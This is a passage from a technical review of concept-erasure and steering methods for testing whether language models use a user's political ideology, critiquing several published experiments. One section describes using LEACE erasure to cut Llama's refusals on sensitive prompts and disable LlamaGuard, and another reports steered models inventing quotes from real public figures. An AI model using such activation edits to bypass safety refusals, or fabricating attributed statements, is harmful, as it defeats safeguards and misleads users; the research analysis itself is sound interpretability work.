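| The contrast falls far more than under random removal, and other abilities hold up | 4.4 and 4.0 | Evidence that the model uses the user's ideology in this task |
| Everything degrades | 4.1 and 3.9, with errors in simple arithmetic | No conclusion about ideology |
| Nothing changes | 6.0 and 2.4 | No evidence of use, though the model may have another copy of the information |
| Both personas move together | 5.4 and 1.8 | The edit changed the default lean, not the response to the user |
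| Only party recognition falls | 6.0 and 2.4, while accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent | The model uses the information to recognise other people's politics, but probably not to choose its own position |
| Only style changes | 6.0 and 2.4, but "death tax" becomes "estate tax" | The direction carried partisan vocabulary more than positions |

The size of the change in word probabilities helps to separate these cases. In the BERT experiments of Elazar and colleagues, removing information about where phrases start gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the same as removing random directions, so probabilities across the whole vocabulary barely changed. Removing named-entity type gave 1.24, compared with 0.08 for random directions. A high divergence shows that the edit changed the output but not in which political direction, so it can't replace the contrast.

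The "everything degrades" pattern is easy to mistake for success because damaged text often contains no clear position. A judge may rate such text as neutral for both personas, which brings the difference between their ratings close to zero. The researcher should have the judge rate coherence separately and check that the model can still answer factual questions about the same policies.

To identify a change that affects only style, the judge needs to rate an answer's position and tone separately. But style and position are not fully independent. *Framing the Narrative* swapped politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in questions about the same policy. This moved answers by an average of 0.88 points across the seven open models. An eraser trained on partisan text might reduce this effect by removing the association between such terms and a political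 side, without changing what the model infers when a user says outright that they are conservative.

The researcher can test whether shared vocabulary explains a fall in the contrast by fitting the eraser on one kind of signal and measuring the contrast with another. For example, they could fit it on users' statements about guns and healthcare, then test it on prompts in which the user gives only a political identity. If the contrast falls there too, shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. Slanted premises are less suitable for this test because they can contain an argument as well as a political signal. Given a premise about pressure on public services, the model could respond to the argument even after the eraser has removed all information about the user's ideology.

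## How removal tests go wrong

A removal test can fail in two ways. The output may stay the same even though the model uses ideology, or it may change even though the model doesn't use it. These errors have different causes, so a check against one may not prevent the other. Most of the evidence comes from research on grammar, gender and sentiment, and the political examples that follow are invented.

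### Ideology that survives the edit

An eraser can reduce linear probes to chance and still leave the model enough information to do its task. In sentence-pair experiments, for example, Rozanova and colleagues erased either the features that determine the right answer or the answer itself, and this usually did little harm to accuracy. They edited the last vector before the classifier that gives the answer, so no later layer of the language model could have rebuilt what they removed.

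Probe scores after erasure also didn't track how much each model's accuracy fell. A probe could still recover the erased answer with 58 percent accuracy in the model whose own accuracy fell most, but with only 41 percent accuracy in a model whose accuracy barely changed. A low probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit removed what the model relies on.

Some of the surviving information may be nonlinear. Elazar and colleagues had assumed that an edit just before the output layer avoids this problem, because that layer is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that the assumption can fail when there are more than two possible outputs. In the earlier gun example, call the number for the policy a (1 for gun rights, −1 for gun control) and the number for the author's approval b. Suppose the output layer gives four words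 these scores:

- "freedom": a + b
- "safety": −a + b
- "tyranny": −a − b
- "violence": a − b

If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, every word has an average score of zero for both right- and left-wing authors. But the model chooses the highest-scoring word, which is always "freedom" or "tyranny" for right-wing authors and "safety" or "violence" for left-wing ones. Comparing only the average scores of "safety" and "freedom" would therefore miss this difference.

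Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then trained classifiers to sort the biographies into invented categories chosen to reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart revealed far less. A linear output layer can therefore recover erased information, but a language model's output layer was not trained to do so and may make little use of what remains.

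Researchers should report accuracy as well as loss for linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations. A probe that gives the correct party a probability of 50.1 percent for every text has a loss close to chance but is always correct.

### Recomputed ideology and backup components

Even after a thorough edit at one layer, later layers can compute ideology again. Editing every token at least stops attention from copying it back from an unedited word such as "Democrat".

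Politicians' names are harder, because the name itself determines the ideology. If the researcher erases ideology at "Rand Paul" before the early MLPs have finished retrieving facts about him, the activation still identifies him, and a later MLP can retrieve his politics. An eraser can't prevent this without also removing the information that identifies him.

Names also make nonlinear probes difficult to interpret. A flexible probe can memorise the ideology of everyone in its training data, so the researcher should test it on politicians it has not seen. But the language model learned about those politicians during its own training, so it may recover their ideology even when the probe can't.

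Ideology erased at one layer can become decodable again at later layers. The main defence is to apply concept scrubbing (erasure at every layer) to every token, and researchers can tell when this is needed by running probes on later layers. If a probe's accuracy is 50 percent immediately after an edit but 85 percent five layers later, an unchanged output doesn't show whether the model uses ideology.

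Other computational pathways can also preserve a behaviour after an erasure, as Barez and colleagues warn. Suppose one attention head writes the ideology signal z into the residual stream, and a later head writes z − r, where r is the amount of that signal already there. Normally r equals z, so the later head adds nothing. If the researcher erases the first head's signal, r becomes zero and the later head writes z. The output stays the same, even though the model had been using the first head.

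A researcher could find the backup head by recording each later head's output with and without the edit. They could then repeat the erasure while holding the backup head's output at its usual value, here zero. If the ideology contrast now falls, the model was relying on the signal from the first head.

After an edit removes ideological information, a model's output can stay the same because other copies survive, the model recomputes the information, or backup components take over. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of ideology. These problems are much less likely to explain a change in output, since they usually hide an effect rather than create one. If the output stays the same after all the checks, the researcher can conclude only that it doesn't depend on the ideological information that the edit removed.

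### Correlated information

Most false positives arise because an eraser removes something correlated with ideology, such as topic, party, region, writing style or the names of particular people. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when a probe could reach perfect accuracy using ideology alone.

Suppose a probe reads two numbers for each text, one for ideology and one for topic, where 1 means guns and −1 means healthcare. Strongly partisan texts have an ideology value of 3 or −3 and can be about either topic. The few weakly partisan texts have an ideology value of 1 or −1, and the right-wing ones happen to be about guns and the left-wing ones about healthcare.

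A probe that uses only ideology classifies every text correctly, and the nearest texts are a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights ideology and topic equally also classifies every text correctly, but its nearest texts are √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Training methods that maximize the margin therefore produce the second probe. Logistic regression on data like these approaches the same solution if training runs long enough.

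INLP would then project out the mixed direction. A strongly right-wing text about guns changes from (3, 1) to (1, −1), so its topic number now indicates healthcare. A strongly left-wing text about guns changes from (−3, 1) to (−2, 2) and still indicates guns. A later layer that reads only the topic number does not use ideology, but after the edit it treats the two texts differently.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem by testing classifiers built not to use a given concept. They trained each classifier on texts that all had the same value of the concept, then froze it and ran INLP to remove the concept from its input, which should have had no effect. But whenever negation words and contradiction were correlated in INLP's training data, removing information about negation words reduced a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences to random guessing. Two tweet classifiers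 fell below 60 percent accuracy after INLP removed information about the author's gender or race. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all three classifiers used the removed concept.

Stopping INLP early did not solve this. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept to remove was sentence length. Their labels matched in 80 percent of the texts. When accuracy began to fall, after about seven passes, the classifier depended more on length than before. Changing only a sentence's length now shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

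These results are a serious problem for INLP. Mean projection and LEACE, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend instead, avoid part of the problem because they don't train a probe, so a few unusual texts near a boundary can't tilt the direction as Kumar and colleagues describe. But they still remove anything whose average differs between left and right.

Suppose ideology z and topic t are each 1 or −1 and agree in 80 percent of texts. The activation is (z, t), and the model's output is t, so the model doesn't use ideology. LEACE changes the activation to (0, t − 0.6z).

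| | Right-wing text on guns | Left-wing text on guns | Average, right-wing texts | Average, left-wing texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| LEACE | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| INLP, two passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contrast of 1.2 came from topic, but a researcher who compared the averages would see it disappear and conclude that the model had used ideology. LEACE also created a difference between left and right among texts about guns, where there was none before. After INLP's first pass, topic still predicts ideology with 80 percent accuracy, so INLP runs a second pass, which removes topic entirely.

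Matching the topics fixes the problem in this example. If each topic has as many right-wing texts as left-wing ones, LEACE removes only z and leaves t intact, and INLP stops after one pass. The correlation objection therefore invalidates a removal test whose eraser was fitted on unmatched texts. A test with matched topics still supports a narrower conclusion, because ideology may be correlated with things the researcher didn't match, such as region or style.

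### Ruling out correlated information

Testing the eraser on an issue left out of its training data can rule out the vocabulary of particular debates as an explanation for its effect. It can't rule out style or region, because a speaker's style and region tend to stay the same across topics. A separate eraser for region would help test whether region explains the effect. If it reduces the contrast between liberal and conservative users as much as the ideology eraser does, the result isn't specific to ideology.

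When studying named politicians, the researcher should fit the eraser on some names and test it on others. Otherwise it may remove what distinguishes a few prominent people. An eraser fitted on all lawmakers removes both party and ideological differences within each party, so comparing members of the same party would show whether the effect involves more than party.

Kumar and colleagues propose using their own experiment as a routine check that a removal method does not affect a classifier that never used the concept. For ideology, a researcher could take texts by conservative authors only and train a small classifier on the model's activations to tell texts about guns from texts about healthcare. Removing ideology from the activations should not change the classifier's accuracy.

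The most revealing texts are those that go against the usual correlation, such as conservatives writing about healthcare and liberals writing about guns. Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

where A is a classifier's accuracy on these texts and A* is the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the concept. If erasing ideology reduced the topic classifier's accuracy on them from 90 to 63 percent, the score would be 0.3, which would indicate considerable damage.

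The choice of layer can also produce a false positive. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a limit on how much a linear classifier's answers can differ between two groups after an erasure, when it has two possible answers. If left- and right-wing texts are equally common and no linear probe beats 50 percent by more than two percentage points, the share of "support" answers can differ between the groups by at most four points. A model's choice between two words depends linearly on its final activation, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect which word scores higher. Erasing ideology from the final layer therefore removes nearly all of the difference between the groups' answers, whatever caused it. A test there can confirm that the answers differed, but it can't show why.

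At earlier layers, the test's outcome is not fixed in advance, but the model has more layers left in which to recompute ideology after its removal. This is another reason to repeat the test at several depths.

### Activations outside the normal range

An erasure can also change the output by producing activations that never occurred in training. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for grammatical number. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes a subject plural, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so later layers may respond unpredictably to the activation that erasing number produces.

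Ideology is probably less vulnerable than number, because there are moderate politicians and many prompts contain no political signal. LEACE moves the liberal and conservative averages to the overall average, which may be close to the activations for such prompts. But if the texts form two distinct groups, there may be no real activations near that average. The researcher can check by measuring how far edited activations are from those for moderate or nonpolitical prompts, and comparing this with the usual distances between unedited activations.

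Erasing an unrelated concept provides a stronger control than removing random directions, which often barely affects a large model. The unrelated concept could be whether a text is in the past tense. To make the comparison fair, its erasure should change the activations by about as much as erasing ideology does. For a single label, LEACE's mean squared change is

‖v‖²/(w·v)

where v is again the covariance between the activations and the label, and w is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. In the earlier two-activation model, this gives 2, the figure found directly. If erasing tense reduces the ideology contrast as much as erasing ideology does, the result is better explained by general damage.

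The earlier checks on coherence, arithmetic and factual knowledge apply here too. If the model passes them, general damage is an unlikely explanation, although its activations may still be abnormal.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues turn these concerns into two measures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They calculate both with validation probes trained on unedited activations from a separate set of texts, chosen so that the target property is independent of the others.

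For removal of a two-valued label, such as left or right, completeness on each text is

C = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the probability that the validation probe gives to "right" after the edit. Selectivity is

S = 1 − δ/m

where δ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probe's probabilities for another property, and m is the largest value δ could take. Both are averaged over the texts. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either of them is low.

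Suppose the validation probe gives "right" a probability of 0.6 after ideology is erased from a text. Completeness is then 0.8. If the probability that the text is about guns falls from 0.9 to 0.7, δ is 0.2 and m is 0.9, so selectivity for topic is 0.78 and reliability is 0.79.

Canby and colleagues applied the measures to BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the hidden verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the subject's number and checked whether the other noun's number changed. Besides INLP, they tested RLACE, which trains a linear projection against a probe. They also tested methods that reverse a property instead of removing it. AlterRep uses INLP's probes but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries, while FGSM follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe. The table gives each method's final-layer results at its most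 reliable setting.

| Method | Effect on the property | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious objections apply to removal, not to probe-based edits in general, but this conclusion needs some qualification. A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one answer an average probability of about 83 percent, but that answer may have been wrong. A probe that assigned a high probability to "singular" for every subject would have low completeness even if no information about number remained. The researchers suggest that validation probes may be unreliable on erased activations because the probes weren't trained on any.

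A new probe trained on the edited activations avoids this problem and shows whether information is still available. The original validation probe is also useful because, like the model's later layers, it was trained on unedited activations and has not adapted to the edit. A study of ideology should therefore report results from both probes.

The comparison also omitted mean projection and LEACE. Correlated information is still a problem with reversal, because if INLP's probes have picked up topic as well as ideology, AlterRep will change both.

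Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) calculated completeness and selectivity for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model similar in size to those in the political studies, in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They compared AlterRep with their own method, which needs no probe and changes the activation to raise the score of one word relative to another. On subject–verb agreement, their method had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. They did not test a removal method.

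Their edit would be a poor test of whether a model uses ideology, because raising the score of "support" relative to "oppose" will push the model towards "support" whether or not ideology influenced its original answer. The results do show that researchers can measure completeness and selectivity in models of this size.

Activation patching is another way to test a probe direction. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, records the activation's component along the probe direction, and substitutes it for the same component on a second prompt. For ideology, the prompts could ask the same question on behalf of a conservative and a liberal user. If substituting the component from the conservative user's prompt moves the answer for the liberal user towards the answer for the conservative one, the model uses information in that component. Because the replacement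 comes from a real prompt, patching is less likely than erasure to produce an abnormal activation.

Patching tests whether changing the ideology component is enough to change the answer, while removal tests whether the answer depends on that component. If patching changes the answer but removal doesn't, the model may have a backup mechanism that compensates when the component is removed. The prompts used for patching must match in topic and style, because patching can also transfer any correlated information that lies along the same direction.

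## Experiments that removed political information

No published study appears to have erased left–right ideology with INLP or LEACE and then measured a model's political stance. Two searches of a preprint archive found only one paper that applied either method to anything political, and it erased a different property. The searches could have missed a study published elsewhere. The closest experiments remove a single party direction, set a group of political features to zero, copy political neurons from one model into another, or erase the difference between political and non-political prompts.

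### Zeroing a party direction

Tam came closest to a left–right test. She used the probe that predicts the party of a tweet's author from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an AUC of 0.945. The averages for Republican and Democratic tweets are 1.94 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction.

Tam ablates party by setting each activation's component along this direction to zero while the model generates text. This is a single pass of INLP. She chose layer 18 as a compromise between layer 14, where the party signal had only just stabilised, and the last layer, which had the highest AUC but no later layers that an edit could affect.

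Tam applied the edit to 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. Supporters of either party could plausibly complete each one in their own way. She also had the model complete them with the party direction strengthened towards the left or the right. The table summarises the five examples she prints.

| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
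|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patient care | give every American comprehensive insurance | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-income workers but might cost jobs | raise the earnings of about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | lead to a public health crisis | be "reckless", according to a Democratic senator | raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions |
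| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for American democracy | a "grave threat", according to Barack Obama | a power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the US Senate | the progressive wing of the Democratic Party | the radical left |

The ablation results are uneven. The description of Sanders is neutral and the minimum-wage completion is balanced, but the Medicare for All completion is recognisably conservative. Tam describes the ablated completions on Obamacare and court packing as left-leaning. That fits the Obamacare example but not the court-packing one, since opposition to enlarging the court came mainly from Republicans. She words both prompts slightly differently in that passage, so she may have had other completions in mind.

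A larger problem is that the examples include no completions from the unedited model. Llama might describe Sanders as a senator from Vermont without any edit, in which case the ablation did nothing. The examples also include only one completion per condition, and a model that samples its words can complete the same sentence differently on another run.

Tam says the edits had systematic and predictable effects across the 150 prompts, but she reports no scores or counts for the full set. She also reports no control with random directions and no new probe on the edited activations to check whether party was still decodable.

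The prompts limit what the ablation could show about whether the model uses political information. None of them includes information about who is asking, so the experiment can't compare responses to people with different ideologies. Tam's test instead measures whether the text becomes neutral, which is a poor criterion because a lean that the model shows to everyone can remain even after all party information is erased.

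### Strengthening the same direction

The amplified completions change more visibly. Tam sorts the changes into three patterns. Some completions reverse position, as with Medicare for All. Others keep the position but change the style and the authorities they cite. In the Obamacare example, both completions oppose repeal, but one quotes a Democratic senator and the other cites medical associations. In the third pattern, the completion cites an invented source.

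Only three of the five examples move clearly in the intended direction. The Obamacare completion stays liberal when Tam pushes it right. The court-packing results look reversed, because pushing left produces a warning against court packing and pushing right produces a defence of its legality. These examples may not be typical, but readers cannot tell how often a push had the expected effect without scores for the other prompts.

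The size of the push is also unclear. One passage defines it relative to the activation's component along the party direction, while another defines it as 15 to 30 percent of the activation's total length. These amounts can differ greatly, because one direction out of 4,096 usually accounts for little of that length.

Tam also steered the model left and right on five questions without explicit political content. When she asked where in the US to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. When she asked about the American Dream, it mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and a conservative radio programme when steered right.

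The answers to her third question, about the biggest challenge facing young people, also differed, but the difference was harder to classify as left or right. The leftward answer mentioned social media and climate change, while the rightward one mentioned affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage. Answers about cars and home energy showed no partisan shift. Tam infers that the party direction matters only for culturally loaded subjects. Five questions are too few to establish this, although the contrast between the answers about cities and those about cars is suggestive.

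The invented sources are the most concerning result for users of these models. At the weakest setting, the rightward completion about Medicare for All cited Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, for a claim of a 20 to 30 percent tax increase. Across the full set, leftward completions attributed statements to Anthony Fauci and four other public figures, and rightward completions attributed statements to two doctors, Marc Siegel and Paul Offit. Tam could not find the source of any of these statements.

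She argues that the party direction carries enough information to match speakers with positions. However, even with the direction set to zero, the model still invented a byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley in its completion about court packing. A count of fabricated sources in the unedited model's completions would show how much of the fabrication comes from pushing the model along the direction.

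### What zeroing leaves behind

Tam offers three explanations for why some completions still lean after the ablation:

- The model may have a general left lean, from its training text or from the people who rated its answers. Such a lean would be spread through its weights and not confined to one direction.
- Party may occupy several directions, of which the ablation removed only one.
- Later layers may rebuild the party signal from redundant copies or through nonlinear interactions.

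A general left lean would explain the Obamacare completion but not the conservative completion about Medicare for All. New probes at layer 18 and later layers could distinguish between the other two explanations.

Judging by Tam's figures, the ablation almost certainly left some political information behind. She also tested the direction between the average Republican and average Democratic activations, which separated the parties with an AUC of only 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the probe direction. The two directions must differ, because parallel directions would rank the tweets identically and have the same AUC.

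Let d be the difference between the party averages, and ω the probe direction scaled to length one. After the ablation, d becomes

d′ = d − (ω·d)ω

which is zero only if d is parallel to ω. The averages therefore stay apart, and a linear probe can still do better than a constant guess whenever they differ. This is an inference from her numbers, since Tam did not test it.

An invented example with similar numbers shows how this can happen. Party z is either 1 or −1, and n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.5, independent of party. The activation is (z + n, n). The party averages differ only in the first number, which separates the parties with an AUC of 0.71. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first does much better, because this cancels the noise and leaves z.

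Zeroing this probe direction, (1, −1), changes the activation to

(z/2 + n, z/2 + n)

Party is now harder to decode, but a new probe would still predict it with an AUC of 0.61. LEACE would instead subtract (z, 0) and leave (n, n), which contains no information about party.

The example also casts doubt on Tam's interpretation of the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 as a sign that several dimensions represent party. In the example, a single variable produces a similar gap because unrelated variation obscures the difference between the averages. Variation in topic or length could have the same effect in real tweets. The gap shows that the ablation was incomplete, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions represent party.

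How much of the signal survived in Llama depends on the activations' covariances, which the paper does not give. The remainder could be small, as in the example. Tam says the ablation attenuates partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality. The 190,491 tweets she already has should be enough to fit LEACE, which could make the removal more complete.

Zero may also be the wrong value for a politically neutral activation. After the edit, the probe's prediction depends only on its constant, b. If b were 1, the probe would assign every ablated prompt a 73 percent probability of being Republican. An offset like this could push some completions to the right, unless Tam centred the activations first.

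### What the party direction contains

Tam used sparse autoencoders to identify what makes up the party signal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of features from a dictionary, which contains many more features than the activation has values. It can use only a few features at a time, which encourages each feature to represent something a person can recognise.

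Her dictionary had 32,768 features, eight for each number in the residual stream. In her first attempt, the average activation used more than 27,000 of them, far too many to interpret. She then limited each activation to 64 features. At layer 18, a probe using only these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations under cross-validation. The difference almost disappeared at the final layer.

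She examined the ten features with the largest weights in the layer-18 probe by reading the 30 tweets that activated each most strongly. Five features responded almost exclusively to tweets from one party. One Republican feature responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. One Democratic feature responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy. Other features were less clearly partisan, including one for heated language whose top tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

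These features suggest that the party direction mixes ideology with subject matter. Voting rights is a topic as well as a Democratic cause. Which party attacks the administration depends on who is president, and that changed twice during the period the tweets cover. Removing or strengthening the direction may therefore change which subjects and speakers the model mentions, even if the policy position it expresses stays the same. This would fit the changes in style and source in the amplified completions.

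Tam used the features to describe the party direction but reports no experiment that removes them individually. Such an experiment could separate topic from ideology. For example, a researcher could zero only the voting-rights feature and check whether answers about taxes change.

### Zeroing political features

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used sparse autoencoders to compare two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. They studied what they call ideological depth, which combines a model's ability to follow political instructions with the number of political features inside it. Llama often refused when they told it to answer as a conservative, while Gemma usually complied. They proposed that Llama refuses because it lacks the features it needs to answer, rather than because of a principled safety rule.

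They used 1,000 questions written to detect politically liberal behaviour in models, 874 to find features and 126 for evaluation. At layer 14 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma, they looked for features that were stronger or more frequent in examples of the liberal behaviour than in counterexamples. They selected 16 features in Llama and 71 in Gemma.

The two versions of the paper describe different ablations. According to the August 2025 abstract, removing one core political feature from an ideologically "deep" model consistently shifted its reasoning on related topics, while the same edit made a "shallow" model refuse more. The body of that version gives no results for this experiment. In the ablation reported in the November 2025 revision, the researchers set all 71 selected features to zero in Gemma, their "deep" model, which then refused more often.

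This is consistent with the idea that a model refuses when it lacks political features. But the revision reports no comparison with 71 randomly chosen features, and zeroing any 71 features could disrupt a model enough to make it refuse. The revision also doesn't report whether the remaining answers moved left or right. The rise in refusals therefore doesn't show that Gemma used the features to take a political side.

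It is also unclear how many of the features affect the output individually. In the August version, Kabir and colleagues edited features while the models processed the words "In my opinion," and scored each feature by how much the rank and probability of the leading next word changed. The highest score for a Gemma feature was 0.88, but at least three-quarters of the scores were near zero. Llama's highest score was only 0.25, although its average was higher. A few features may therefore cause most of the effect in Gemma, and zeroing features one at a time would identify them. However, the score measures any change in the next word, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is political.

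The paper's claim that Gemma has 7.3 times as many political features as Llama also needs caution. That ratio is based on the average number of features that became active on a political statement. A feature for conditional grammar or the word "government" would count if it responded to any word in the statement. Across all 126 statements, the totals were 18,458 for Gemma and 4,412 for Llama, a ratio of about 4.2.

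Some of the difference may come from the autoencoders. The two models' autoencoders came from separate projects, and Llama's was trained on the base model rather than the chat model used in the experiment. An autoencoder that allows more features to be active at once will produce a higher count even if the underlying model contains no more political information.

Kabir and colleagues checked what the features represent by giving GPT-4o-mini short descriptions of the active features and asking it to name the topic of each statement. It did much better with Gemma's features than with Llama's, which often described syntax or procedure. However, the prompt also contained the statement itself, with an instruction to ignore it, so GPT-4o-mini could have used the statement to name the topic. The comparison between Gemma and Llama may still be informative, since the prompts for both included the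 statement. It supports the claim that Gemma's autoencoder describes political topics more clearly, but not the claim that the features represent a left–right position.

### Copying political neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model to give right-wing answers about one topic, such as race, also shifts its answers on others, such as the economy. They worked with neurons, the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes before it writes to the residual stream.

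They took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a set of about 6,000 political instructions, each with left- and right-leaning answers. For each of six topics, they trained one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran the same text through both copies and gave every neuron a score,

S = √[Σ(a(right) − a(left))²/T]

where a is the neuron's activation at a token of the response, and T is the number of response tokens. Because both copies process the same words, a high score reflects what the training changed and not a difference in the text.

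Neurons that passed a threshold on all six topics counted as general political neurons and made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons. Another 0.65 percent or so counted as topic-specific, which under the paper's formula means that they passed for at least one topic but not for all six. A neuron that passed for five topics therefore counts as specific to each of the five. According to the preprint, most political neurons are in the topmost layers, but according to the abstract that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, they are in the middle and later layers.

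To test what the neurons do, the researchers recorded their activations in copies trained to lean right and inserted them into the original models as they wrote answers. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as left- or right-leaning. The original models' answers mostly leaned left. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right across topics. Inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations strongly affected answers on the matching topic and had only small effects on the others.

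This is evidence that a small share of neurons can transfer a stance from one model to another, and that some of them affect answers on many topics. But the researchers added right-wing activations instead of removing political information, so the result doesn't show that the original model relies on these neurons for its left-leaning answers or uses them to respond to a user's politics.

The neurons' location also matters because activations near the output largely reflect the words a model is about to write. Copying these activations from a model that is writing a right-wing answer could transfer the answer's wording without the process that produced it. A useful comparison would copy activations from an equal number of other neurons in the same layers.

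Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop training on one topic from affecting the rest. They froze the general neurons so that training could not change them, which reduced the unwanted shift on other topics by 20 percent on average. Freezing 5 percent of the model's neurons was enough. The paper calls this method inhibition, but frozen neurons still work normally when the model runs, so the experiment tested their role in acquiring a stance during training, not whether the model needs them afterwards.

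A researcher could run a removal test by setting the same general neurons in the original model to their average activations and comparing the model's answers to liberal and conservative users.

### Erasing whether a prompt is political

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase information about whether a prompt is political at all. They wanted to know whether models refuse sensitive prompts because the requests are harmful or because they are political. If models refuse because the requests are political, erasing that information should reduce refusals.

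The researchers assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. For the other half, the researchers took a collection of prompts about subjects sensitive in China and adapted them to other countries. A language model rewrote the material as direct requests, such as one for evidence that Turkey's president had lied.

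To fit LEACE, they compared 150 of these prompts with 150 about taboo subjects outside politics. They then ran the models on the political prompts with the erasure in place. GPT-4o sorted the chat models' responses into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures, where a failure is an irrelevant or nonsensical response. The refusal rate is

complete refusals / (complete refusals + partial refusals + answers)

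The researchers also tested LlamaGuard 3 and PromptGuard, which are models that screen prompts for safety.

| Model | Measure | Before erasure, % | After erasure, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal rate | 63.06 | 14.89 |
| OLMo 7B | Refusal rate | 20.95 | 9.36 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Prompts labelled unsafe | 44.23 | No usable output |
| PromptGuard | Prompts labelled malicious | 95.86 | 95.72 |
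| PromptGuard | Prompts labelled as jailbreaks | 3.97 | 4.11 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political content and that OLMo is much less so. Erasing political information lowered Llama's refusal rate by 48 percentage points and OLMo's by 12. But OLMo refused far fewer prompts before the erasure, and the proportional reductions were closer, at 76 percent for Llama and 55 percent for OLMo.

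A more serious problem is that the refusal rate excludes failed responses. Suppose a model refuses 63 of 100 prompts and answers the other 37. After a damaging edit, it produces nonsense for 80 prompts, refuses 3 of the remaining 20 and answers 17. Its refusal rate falls from 63 to 15 percent, even though it answers fewer prompts than before. The paper doesn't report how often the two chat models failed after the erasure, so readers can't rule out that the same thing happened to them.

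After the erasure, all of LlamaGuard 3's outputs were failures. This is better evidence of general damage than of a successful attack on the model's safeguards, to which Yadav and colleagues compare it. A model that had lost only the concept of politics should still be able to label a prompt safe or unsafe.

The researchers checked the erasure with a logistic probe. Before the edit, the probe distinguished political prompts from the others with 100 percent accuracy in both chat models, OLMo and Llama. Afterwards, its accuracy was 46.33 percent for OLMo and 35 percent for Llama. On the full set of political prompts, it was 1.1 percent for OLMo and 53.27 percent for Llama.

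These figures are weaker evidence of erasure than they appear. With only 300 prompts, perfect accuracy on the probe's own training texts would mean little. The full set contains only political prompts, so a probe that labelled everything non-political would score zero on it. The score of 1.1 percent therefore does not establish that the activations had lost the distinction between political and non-political prompts. Non-political prompts not used to fit LEACE would have been a better test.

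The small sample also makes the edit unreliable, since 300 prompts are far too few to estimate the covariances that LEACE needs. The researchers do not report a control experiment in which they erased random directions or an unrelated concept.

Refusals could also have fallen because the edit removed information that correlates with political content. The political prompts differ from the taboo ones in the countries and leaders they mention and in the type of request. If a model refuses one group more than the other, the activations will also differ in whatever leads to refusal, and LEACE will remove part of that signal. If refusal rates for the taboo prompts fell as far as those for the political prompts, the edit probably weakened refusal in general, but the paper reports rates only for the political prompts.

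A change in refusals, in either direction, is weak evidence of how a model uses political information. Refusals fell in Llama and OLMo when Yadav and colleagues erased the political label, but rose in Gemma when Kabir and colleagues zeroed its political features. These results are compatible because the models, the prompts and the information removed were all different. Most of the prompts in one experiment asked for something sensitive, while those in the other asked for an opinion.

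Even a flawless version of the LEACE experiment would leave left–right ideology largely untested. If the best linear predictor gives a left-wing and a right-wing prompt the same score for being political, LEACE subtracts the same vector from both, and the difference between them does not change. The model could lose the information that a request concerns politics and still respond differently to the two sides.

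## Experiments that steered along ideology directions

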